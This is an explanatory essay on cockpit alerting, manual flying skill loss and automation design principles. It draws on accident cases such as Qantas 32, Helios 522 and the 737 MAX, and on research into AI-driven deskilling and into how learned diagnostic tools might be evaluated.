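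To support such a figure, the developers would have to measure supervisors during ordinary work, without telling them when a test is coming, and count those who never notice the fault. They could also program the payment system to stop after 50 payments until the supervisor approves more, a limit that would hold even if the supervisor had left the room.

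## Qantas 32, Helios 522 and the design of alerts

A good alert saves pilots from having to diagnose a problem themselves, which is slow. Alerts do this well for single faults but badly in an alert cascade, in which one underlying fault sets off many alerts. Even a single alert can mislead pilots if it has two meanings.

### How an aircraft ranks its alerts

Airbus calls its alerting function ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitoring). It monitors the aircraft's systems, displays a message when something goes wrong, and lists the steps of the procedure underneath. It has three levels of alert.

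| Level | Signal | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Red message with a warning sound | Respond immediately |
| 2 | Amber message with a different sound | Take note, then act |
| 1 | Amber message, no sound | Take note |

When several faults occur together, ECAM puts the most important procedure first, and the crew complete it before starting the next. A more important alert interrupts a less important one. Messages at the end of the queue may not fit on the screen.

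Some rankings are much finer. The FAA's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013), which compiles the agency's rules and guidance, includes a list of 23 ranks for terrain-warning equipment. A windshear warning comes first. The routine callout of V1, the speed after which pilots must continue the take-off, comes fifth, just above the callout for a failed engine. The V1 callout is not an alert, but it is useless if it comes a few seconds late.

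Designers also reduce the number of alerts. Berman, Kochan and colleagues (2017), in *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck*, a NASA study of five airliner types, define four ways of doing so:

- Inhibition holds back a valid alert at a bad moment, such as an air conditioning fault late in the take-off run.
- Suppression removes an alert when the system judges the data behind it unreliable.
- A collector message replaces several similar alerts with different causes, so that "DOORS" can stand for three open doors.
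- An umbrella message replaces several alerts with the same cause. "Engine failure" can stand for the loss of that engine's generator, hydraulic pump and air supply.

Only the umbrella message amounts to a diagnosis, and engineers have to foresee the cause in order to write it.

The US rule on crew alerting, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to help pilots identify what is wrong and decide what to do. Pilots must be able to detect and understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear together. Manufacturers must prioritise warnings and cautions within each category where necessary, and each warning or caution must reach the crew through at least two senses. Pilots must be able to silence it unless another rule requires it to continue. But an aircraft can rank 40 alerts correctly without showing the crew that they share a cause.

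### Fifty messages from one engine

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when a turbine disc in one of its engines burst. Fragments tore through the left wing and the belly, damaging about 650 wires, according to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). Faults appeared in the fuel, hydraulic, electrical, braking and flight control systems, and in the other engines.

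Five pilots were in the cockpit because a check captain was in training and another was supervising him. The supervisor, David Evans, said in an interview reprinted in Australian Flying's *Inside the Qantas A380 engine emergency* that he counted 43 messages in the first minute and about ten more after that. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated more than 120 checklists, according to Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016). Repetition may explain part of the difference, since resetting the fuel computer brought back procedures that the crew had already completed.

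The first procedure, for an overheated turbine, nearly trapped the crew in a loop. It required them to reduce the engine to idle and wait 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two. The overheat message then returned and the 30 seconds started again. Evans said the first officer had started a stopwatch, so the crew knew they had waited long enough and shut the engine down.

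The autopilot still worked and the aircraft had plenty of fuel, so the crew flew a holding pattern while they went through the messages. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes. The crew landed safely an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst.

The pilots questioned the list and did not follow every instruction on it. The damage was on the left, where the green hydraulic system ran, but ECAM also showed faults in the yellow system, which the two right-hand engines powered. The pilots wondered whether ECAM itself was broken, and checked the engine and hydraulic displays before deciding to work through the messages as they appeared. They later refused to transfer fuel through a damaged wing, although the imbalance between the wings reached nearly ten tonnes. Evans recalled that ECAM displayed an instruction to move fuel forward from the tail, then a message that this transfer was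 unavailable.

Airbus told the ATSB that every message was valid because it corresponded to an actual condition of the aircraft. De Crespigny (2012), in *QF32 Book*, a discussion with readers on his website, wrote that many checklists were incorrect because of failed sensors and faulty system logic. Both can be partly right. A message can correctly indicate a fuel imbalance even if its procedure is suitable only when the fuel pipes are intact. But Airbus found that a monitor had registered an open electrical switch as closed, which prevented part of the electrical system from recovering. It planned a software change to correct this and released another that made the status of the tail fuel tank clearer.

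Some of the best evidence came from outside the alerting system. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the fuel leak on a seat-back screen showing the view from a tail camera. The second officer, who had gone into the cabin to look, then saw the leak through a window.

The crew also had trouble calculating whether the runway was long enough. They entered nine failed systems into a program, which added a safety margin for each one. The required distance came out longer than the runway, so the program returned no result. When the crew tried again with the aircraft's actual weight, the program showed 100 metres to spare. Airbus later calculated that the real margin with maximum braking was about 1,700 metres.

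The extra pilots made announcements, inspected the damage and checked decisions. The ATSB thought two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, though they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. Evans hoped so too, but said nobody would ever know. Time probably mattered more than the number of pilots, because the same messages could have been fatal on an aircraft that was hard to control, however many people were there to read them.

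### One horn with two meanings

Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737-300, took off from Larnaca for Athens on 14 August 2005 with 121 people on board. The switch that controls cabin pressurisation was set to manual instead of automatic. An engineer had tested the cabin for leaks overnight and may have left the switch on manual, and the crew missed the setting during three sets of checks. As the aircraft climbed, the air in the cabin became too thin.

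At about 12,000 feet, a horn sounded to warn the pilots about cabin pressure. On the 737, the same horn also signals that the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, which can happen only on the ground. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's accident investigation board (AAIASB), explains why experienced pilots could confuse the two warnings. Pilots hear the take-off warning when they test it and when they forget a setting, and they respond by pulling back the throttles. Most never hear the cabin pressure warning in airline service.

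Eight seconds after the horn began, the crew disconnected the autopilot. They then disconnected the autothrottle and pulled back the throttles, but soon re-engaged both systems and continued climbing. They should have put on their oxygen masks and stopped the climb. The captain radioed the company and, according to the dispatcher, reported a take-off configuration warning. The board could not rule out that he had understood the horn and used the wrong name for it, but his actions suggested that he had not understood it.

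At about 17,000 feet, a general caution light came on. Two events around then could have triggered it. The thin air had reduced the flow that cooled the electronic equipment, and the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped. Because the crew left the light on for 53 seconds, the second event could not trigger it again, and nothing prompted them to look for another indication overhead. They concentrated on the cooling equipment.

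The horn sounded throughout, which made it harder to think. The button to silence the horn was beside the pressurisation controls, so pilots would not look for it until they had recognised the problem.

The engineer on the radio gave the captain the right hint when he asked him to confirm that the pressurisation panel was set to automatic. The captain responded by asking where the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment were. Lack of oxygen may already have been affecting him. His last transmission ended less than eight minutes after the horn began. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and everyone on board died.

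The board listed the crew's failure to identify the warnings as a direct cause and Boeing's ineffective response to earlier pressurisation incidents as an underlying one. Boeing took steps to reduce the confusion during the inquiry, according to FlightGlobal's *Similarity of alarm sounds highlighted*, and the FAA ordered better procedures for interpreting the horn. EASA (2009) was still warning airlines about the shared sound four years after the crash.

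FAA guidance recommends fewer than ten distinct tones in a cockpit, because pilots cannot reliably remember more. That limit encourages designers to reuse sounds, which the Helios accident showed to be dangerous. A spoken alert names the problem, so designers don't have to choose between adding a tone and reusing one. *Effects of Acoustic Design Parameters of Aural Alerts on Reaction Time*, a laboratory experiment with 30 people, found that shortening sounds and the gaps between them sped up reactions, most of all for alerts that combined a tone with a voice. However, the Helios crew reacted quickly enough but didn't know what the horn meant.

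### Several alerts and no diagnosis

The 737 MAX crashes show a third pattern. One false angle-of-attack reading set off the stall warning that shakes the control column, and messages that the two pilots' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also had a general caution light. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and only the third stopped MCAS.

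The airspeed and altitude messages were correct, because the readings did disagree. But no alert identified the sensor or directed the pilots to the stabiliser, the most urgent danger. An umbrella message could have done so, but only if engineers had traced the effects of a false angle of attack through every system that used it.

Such failures are common in accidents. In *Analysis of Alerting System Failures in Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2017), Randall Mumaw reviewed 46 airline accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, either no alert covered the hazard or a relevant alert did not help the crew enough. He grouped the failures by whether crews had trouble detecting the hazard, understanding it, choosing an action, prioritising it or carrying it out. Because he reviewed only accidents, his findings cannot show how often alerts prevent them.

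### From recommendations to law

In 1996, an FAA team found that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews to "discern the primary failure", and called for better diagnostic tools. After Air France 447, the BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for similar cases. The file on that recommendation was closed in February 2019, with EASA's response rated "partially adequate".

Seven months later, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and rank them better (A-19-15), and require such tools on airliners once the standards existed (A-19-16). The board wanted pilots to see the most important action first when many alerts appear.

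Congress addressed part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not approve an airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions. The 737 still used an older system of caution lights and separate indicator lights, and two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, had not yet been approved. In December 2022, Congress amended the law to exempt designs submitted for approval before 27 December 2020.

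In return, Congress required every MAX to have an additional angle-of-attack value, calculated from other measurements, to compare with the two sensors' readings, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing must include both in new aircraft starting one year after the 737-10 is approved, and airlines must have them in existing aircraft within three years of that approval.

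These changes are narrower than the NTSB's recommendations, but they may help more in a repeat of the MAX accidents. With a third value, the aircraft can identify a false sensor reading before it sets off a cascade, which is safer than using a diagnostic tool to sort out the cascade afterwards. The changes would not have helped the crew of Qantas 32, because many of that aircraft's systems really were damaged.

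### Learned diagnosis

A learned diagnostic tool would search for the shared cause of a group of alerts. Engineers could simulate thousands of failures, record the alerts that each produces, and train a model to infer the cause from the alerts. The model would compare possible causes by how often each occurs and how often each produces the observed pattern of alerts.

Suppose that a column shaker and disagreeing speeds and altitudes appear together. A false angle-of-attack sensor occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and produces this pattern 90 percent of the time. A blocked air pressure probe is three times as common but produces it only 2 percent of the time. If these are the only possible causes, the probability that the sensor is at fault is:

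(1 × 0.90) ÷ (1 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.02) = 94 percent

That would be useful to a crew with three checklists in front of them. But the 94 percent depends on the list of causes being complete. If the training data included no failure in which debris cut 650 wires, the model would still divide all the probability among the causes it was trained on, and might assign most of it to one of them. Evans said that Qantas could not reproduce flight 32 in a simulator even afterwards.

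A wrong diagnosis can also lead a crew to switch off working equipment, as when the Lufthansa A321 crew briefly switched off the unit connected to their one good angle-of-attack sensor.

The next calculation uses invented figures to show how accurate a tool has to be. Suppose crews working alone handle 80 percent of cascades successfully. With the tool, they always succeed when its diagnosis is right but only 20 percent of the time when it is wrong, because they trust it for too long.

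| How often the tool is right | Crews that succeed with the tool | Compared with 80 percent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 96 percent | Better |
| 75 percent | 80 percent | Same |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | Worse |

A tool could be right 95 percent of the time on familiar failures and 50 percent on unfamiliar ones. An average over mostly familiar failures would hide the difference, so developers should test the tool on types of failure that they deliberately left out of its training. They should also measure how often crews recover from its mistakes.

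Language models could also help crews find and compare procedures. The first officer of Lion Air 610 took some time to find a checklist that an assistant might have found at once. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant meant to identify uncertainty and let pilots trace its reasoning, was one of ten finalists chosen from 50 entries in EASA's September competition. Ryan reports that conference attendees voted for the winners, which tests the system's appeal but not whether it helps crews in a cascade. His account includes no results from trials with pilots. Developers would need to compare crews with and without the assistant, including in cases where its advice is wrong.

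An assistant that reads only the alerts also misses anything the alerts don't cover. It would not have known about the fuel streaming from the Qantas wing unless someone told it or connected it to the camera. Fluent wording could make a weak diagnosis more persuasive, whereas the crew at least became suspicious when two ECAM messages contradicted each other.

De Crespigny says his crew never acted on a single indication, and looked for confirmation from related systems before starting a checklist. A diagnostic tool could support this habit by showing which measurements fit its diagnosis, which do not, and what the pilots could check to confirm it or rule it out. If two causes are plausible, it could begin with an action that is safe for both.

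Crews do not always have time for such checks. On Helios 522, the captain heard the correct diagnosis as a question during a confusing conversation and did not act on it. An assistant that recognised the falling cabin pressure would have needed to say "oxygen masks on" first and explain once the pilots were breathing oxygen.

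## Manual flying skill before and after the training reforms

Pilots still have to fly the aircraft after even a perfect alert, but crews who spend most of each flight supervising an autopilot get little practice at flying by hand. Researchers have warned since at least the 1980s that their skills may fade, though some of these skills last much longer than others. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

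### Handling the aircraft and keeping track of it

Automation can leave airline pilots inactive in the cockpit even when they fly regularly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots followed assigned courses, heights and speeds in a simulator with different amounts of automation. During the arrival, they missed 8 percent of the assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on. When they flew by hand, they missed 23 percent with the flight director and 15 percent without it. The researchers called this rustiness. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

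The researchers then took away the flight computer, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune a beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Abandon the approach at the right place | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 |

Only one pilot finished without a mistake. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next.

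The 16 pilots had similar trouble with faulty instruments. The usual alerts had been secretly disabled, but all 16 noticed when the airspeed readings went wrong, and 15 diagnosed the fault. Even so, 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

Every two minutes or so, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep these skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but distractible people may also navigate badly for other reasons. The experiment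 had no comparison group of pilots who rarely used automation, so it cannot show how much skill these 16 pilots had lost through using it.

### Recent practice against long experience

If skills fade through disuse, pilots who have recently flown by hand should do better than those who have not. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested this on 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. Each flew a simulated approach with one engine shut down, a shifting crosswind and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, and then had to abandon the landing. An examiner rated 22 percent of the pilots tolerable but notably weak, although all had just passed their regular licence check.

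The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month predicted performance better than total flight hours, which did not predict it at all. The relationship was strongest for holding a steady airspeed, where the correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. These findings are tentative because Ebbatson tested dozens of correlations, and a few would appear by chance. Pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

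Long-haul pilots have less choice about how often they fly by hand, since they make only a few landings a month. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline picked them at random, which kept confident volunteers from skewing the result. After the autopilot and flight director failed, seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The average errors were more conclusive, with the captains deviating from the runway centreline by about two and a half times as much as the first officers.

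But the captains were also 20 years older. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated age from practice by analysing 126 pilots in four groups. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes these groups in more detail.

| Group | Average age | Flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
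| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of accuracy. If age or time since flight school had mattered most, the short-haul captains should have flown worse than the long-haul first officers, but they did not. The aircraft could also explain some of the difference, because every long-haul pilot flew the Airbus A340 and every short-haul pilot flew the much lighter A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but nobody tested both groups on the same aircraft.

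These results conflict with Casner's less than they first appear to, because Casner's team counted only large errors, such as a course needle at the edge of its scale, while the German researchers measured small ones. Without practice, pilots seem to fly less precisely by hand, and they can fail completely at the thinking that manual flying requires.

Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They rated their own skills highly, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence.

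### Two crews who pulled back

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. The captain reduced power to slow down, and the crew lowered the landing gear. The autopilot held the altitude by raising the nose, and the speed fell from about 180 knots to 131 in less than half a minute. Neither pilot reacted to the low-speed cues on the displays. The control column then began to shake and the autopilot disconnected.

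The wing had not stalled when the stall warning came on. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions that makes the warning come on at a higher speed. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the captain added some power but pulled the column back, which stalled the aircraft. A stick pusher moved the column forward three times to lower the nose, and he overrode it. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the warning began, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

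Automation had flown most of the approach, but the captain had struggled with basic flying since long before the flight. He had failed his first attempts at four pilot qualifications, and the NTSB concluded that he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying. He would have needed more practice to learn the skill as well as to maintain it.

On 28 December 2014, AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320, was flying from Surabaya to Singapore when a cracked solder joint repeatedly set off alerts about the rudder. Someone in the cockpit tried to clear them by resetting a circuit breaker, which the recommended procedures did not allow in flight. This disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection, and the aircraft began to roll. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that nine seconds passed before either pilot made a manual input.

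The first officer then pulled back and the aircraft climbed steeply. According to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*, the captain called out "pull down", an ambiguous command that the first officer took to mean pull. Later both men moved their sidesticks at once, as the pilots of Air France 447 had, and their inputs conflicted. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. Neither pilot had received upset recovery training on the A320. In its training guidance at the time, Airbus held that the aircraft's protections made such training unnecessary.

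### Why stall recovery changed

Before these accidents, airline pilots practised recovering only from the approach to a stall. Examiners expected them to lose as little altitude as possible, so they learned to add power and hold the nose roughly where it was. This technique works while air still flows smoothly over the wing. In a full stall, drag may exceed the thrust available, and power alone will not recover the aircraft. On aircraft with engines mounted under the wings, adding thrust also tends to push the nose up.

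Lowering the nose costs height, but height can be turned into speed. Ignoring drag and thrust, the drop needed to accelerate from speed v₁ to v₂ is:

height = (v₂² − v₁²) ÷ 2g

An aircraft that descends to gain speed loses about 300 feet going from 100 knots to 130, ignoring drag and engine thrust. Flight 3407 was roughly 1,600 feet above the ground when its stall warning began, so the pilot had enough height to do this, although he had been trained to lose as little altitude as possible.

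In 2012, the FAA told examiners to stop grading pilots' stall recoveries against a fixed altitude loss. In the standard recovery, the pilot now starts by disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle. The pilot then pushes the nose down, using trim if necessary, until the stall warning stops, and then levels the wings and adjusts the thrust.

This recovery is part of upset prevention and recovery training. For flight 8501, KNKT defined an upset as an unintended nose-up angle above 25 degrees, nose-down angle above 10 degrees or bank above 45 degrees, or a speed that is wrong for the conditions. The classroom part covers aerodynamics and how an aircraft trades height for speed. In the simulator, pilots learn to notice a developing upset and stop it early, then practise recovering from extreme attitudes and full stalls. They also feel the stick pusher operate. One of Colgan's training pilots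 estimated that 75 percent of pilots who experienced it in the simulator tried to override it.

### Simulators that could not stall properly

A training simulator calculates an aircraft's motion from a model based mainly on flight tests. Test pilots spend little time beyond the stall, so older models had hardly any data there and the simulated motion could be wrong. A real aircraft may drop a wing or respond sluggishly to the controls while the simulated one stays easy to control, and pilots can learn a recovery that works only in the simulator. Poor stall modelling in a DC-8 simulator contributed to a crash in Virginia in 1996.

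NASA and Boeing began work on the gap in the late 1990s. They measured the forces on model aircraft in wind tunnels at angles far beyond normal flight, including tests on a rig that rotated the model. The resulting simulation reproduced stall flight tests reasonably well, but the standard training simulation did not.

Congress ordered stall and upset training for airline pilots in 2010, after the Colgan crash, and the FAA issued the rule in 2013. Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply, partly because their simulators needed new aerodynamic models. In Europe, airlines had to give their existing pilots this training from May 2016. Since December 2019, new commercial pilots there have also had to take an advanced course that includes at least three hours in a real aeroplane.

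### Whether the training works

The evidence for upset-recovery training is more limited than the rules might suggest. In *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training Conducted Using Two Different Flight Simulation Devices* (Leland, Rogers and colleagues, 2009), pilots trained in the classroom and simulator recovered from upsets in a real aerobatic aeroplane significantly better than untrained pilots. But *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report* (Gawron, 2002) found no significant difference between five groups of new airline pilots with different mixes of upset training and aerobatic experience. Each group had only eight pilots, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Both experiments predate the current rules and simulator models.

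Landman and colleagues found that even recent training can fail when a stall surprises the pilot. Neither Leland nor Gawron measured what pilots remember years later, although European guidance lets airlines spread the recurrent exercises over three years.

Pilots can also apply the new stall training in the wrong situation. In February 2019, the first officer of an Atlas Air Boeing 767 cargo flight wrongly believed the aircraft was stalling, although no stall warning had sounded, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed in Texas, killing all three people on board. Pilots should therefore practise recognising a stall as much as recovering from one.

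In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, calls upset training "only a partial solution" and considers weak everyday hand-flying one reason pilots need it. He described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level with the flight control computers in their most basic mode. At one airline, 25 to 30 percent of pilots began using the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, although their landings were not necessarily bad.

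### How much hand-flying airlines allow

Advani's company surveyed training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. All the European respondents said their pilots practised hand-flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. Across the whole sample, 17 percent said their pilots practised it only in simulators, and 30 percent said they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents wrote that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand-flying on passenger flights. Where airlines permit it, some pilots avoid it because they fear that the airline's flight data monitoring will flag their deviations.

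The survey was small and relied on managers describing their own airlines, so it is better evidence of airline policy than of pilot skill. The FAA recommends giving pilots more opportunities to fly manually and warns against overly prescriptive automation policies, while EASA's June 2025 bulletin puts more emphasis on assessing the risk first.

There is a serious case for leaving the automation on. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in good weather, got too slow and struck the runway with the tail. The pilots in Casner's study missed more speeds when flying by hand than when using the autopilot. On flight 3407, the stick pusher responded correctly three times, and the aircraft might have recovered if the captain had not overridden it. Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control on jets with envelope protection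 than on earlier jets, though the newer jets also differ in other ways.

Suppose, for illustration, that automation cuts upsets from ten per 10 million flights to one, but crews out of practice recover from only 50 percent of them instead of 80. Crashes still fall from 2 to 0.5 per 10 million flights. Even if every crew failed to recover, there would be only one crash, so no loss of skill could cancel the benefit in this example. Restoring the crews' old skill would cut crashes further, from 0.5 to 0.2. Airlines can use automation and also keep crews in practice, since simulator training puts no passengers at risk. Practice matters most for failures that remove the automation's protection, as on Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501.

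Simulator sessions would also suit the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest. An airline could switch off the map and flight computer, or show pilots conflicting instrument readings without telling them about the fault. The researchers think computer-based simulators, which are much cheaper than full ones, may be enough for this.

### Skill loss from learned tools

The best-known evidence on whether machine-learning tools erode skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how often experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected polyps on the video while a doctor examines the bowel.

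| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3 percent |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less attentive when it is off.

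The study cannot establish that the AI caused the decline. It had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. The last row of the table partly supports this doubt. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, detection with the AI should have been at least as high as before, but it was lower, though that smaller difference could be chance. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and a change in attention might reverse quickly.

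People who are still learning may face a different risk. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 percent, though the experiment measured learning over only a single session. The result matters for aviation because Casner's reassuring findings about hand-flying apply only to pilots who once learned it well, and a pilot who trains with an assistant from the start might never reach that level.

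*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* applies aviation's remedy to surgery, recommending that trainees keep practising without AI and that hospitals periodically assess them on it. Aviation's record suggests that this will be harder than it sounds, because many airlines restrict hand-flying despite years of official encouragement.

The closest counterpart to the colonoscopy software among the machine-learning functions nearing use in cockpits is a neural network that detects other aircraft on camera and marks them for the pilot. If pilots stop searching the sky themselves, they will catch fewer of the aircraft the network misses, even though the network hasn't changed. The manufacturer could test for this by giving the display to a random half of a group of pilots for a year, then putting all of them in a simulator without it and counting how many aircraft each half spots.

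## Design principles from Billings to joint cognitive systems

Engineers have had formal advice on dividing work between people and machines since the mid-20th century. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared the two in 11 statements, now known as the Fitts list, in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*.

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
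|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better. Fitts and colleagues were more cautious, and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. At least one entry is now outdated because of machine learning. The list includes inductive reasoning among human strengths, but training a network on examples is a form of inductive reasoning.

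The report's foreword mentions a view that people are "extremely poor monitors" of machines and that machines should do most of the monitoring. Airliner designers mostly did the opposite. A prototype described in the University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* returns to the older idea by having the pilot fly while the automation monitors and steps in when needed. This would keep pilots in practice, but the automation could also step in wrongly, as MCAS did.

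*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reviews six decades of objections to the list. Jordan argued in 1963 that once engineers can describe a person's job in machine terms, they can build a machine to replace the person. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Casner's experiment with Boeing 747 pilots supports their view, because automation had changed what the pilots kept track of as well as what they did with their hands. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple theory of why engineers automate some tasks and not others, but do not offer it as a design method.

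### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operators, who usually have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

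Operators who take over from automation need skills that it has kept them from practising. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators controlling a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 had a few seconds.

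Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The most basic problem, which remains even if the operator stays alert, is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, but can follow how the computer reached them only if it uses methods and a pace that people can follow, which may mean giving up methods that work better.

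Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the left wing down to counter the uneven thrust while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. To avoid hidden faults like this, Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, and objected to designs that imitate the gradual decline of a tired person.

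She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. Others had raised parts of this argument earlier. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists seven questions that Edwards put to designers in 1977, including whether pilots fly worse when an equipment failure suddenly puts them back in control.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to her own field. It argues that human factors engineers treat variation in what people do as a liability, although their procedures and designs work only because people adapt them. The crew of Qantas 32 adapted their procedures when they refused to transfer fuel through a damaged wing.

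### Billings's principles

Billings (1991) turned such concerns into principles for the cockpit in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written at NASA. Billings reasoned that pilots must be in command because they are legally responsible for the flight. The other principles follow from that one. The table pairs each principle with a feature that meets or breaks it. Some of these features come from later accidents.

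| Principle | Cockpit feature |
|---|---|
| The pilot must be in command | Broken by engine controllers that cut an overspeeding engine to idle whether or not the others are running, with no way for pilots to prevent it |
| The pilot must be involved | Met by the Airbus A320, which waits for the pilot to act before it starts a programmed descent from cruise |
| The pilot must be informed | Broken on Air France 447, where the fault screen listed the functions lost but not the cause |
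| The pilot must be able to monitor the automation | Partly met by the A320's thrust levers, which stay still while the automation changes engine power, though a display shows the power |
| The automation must be predictable | Broken by the Boeing 777 autothrottle, which could wake up when off but not when in HOLD |
| The automation must monitor the pilot | Met by the warning that sounds if the flaps are wrongly set for take-off |
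| Each must know what the other intends | Broken by MCAS, which the Lion Air pilots did not know about and which treated their trimming as a reason to start again |

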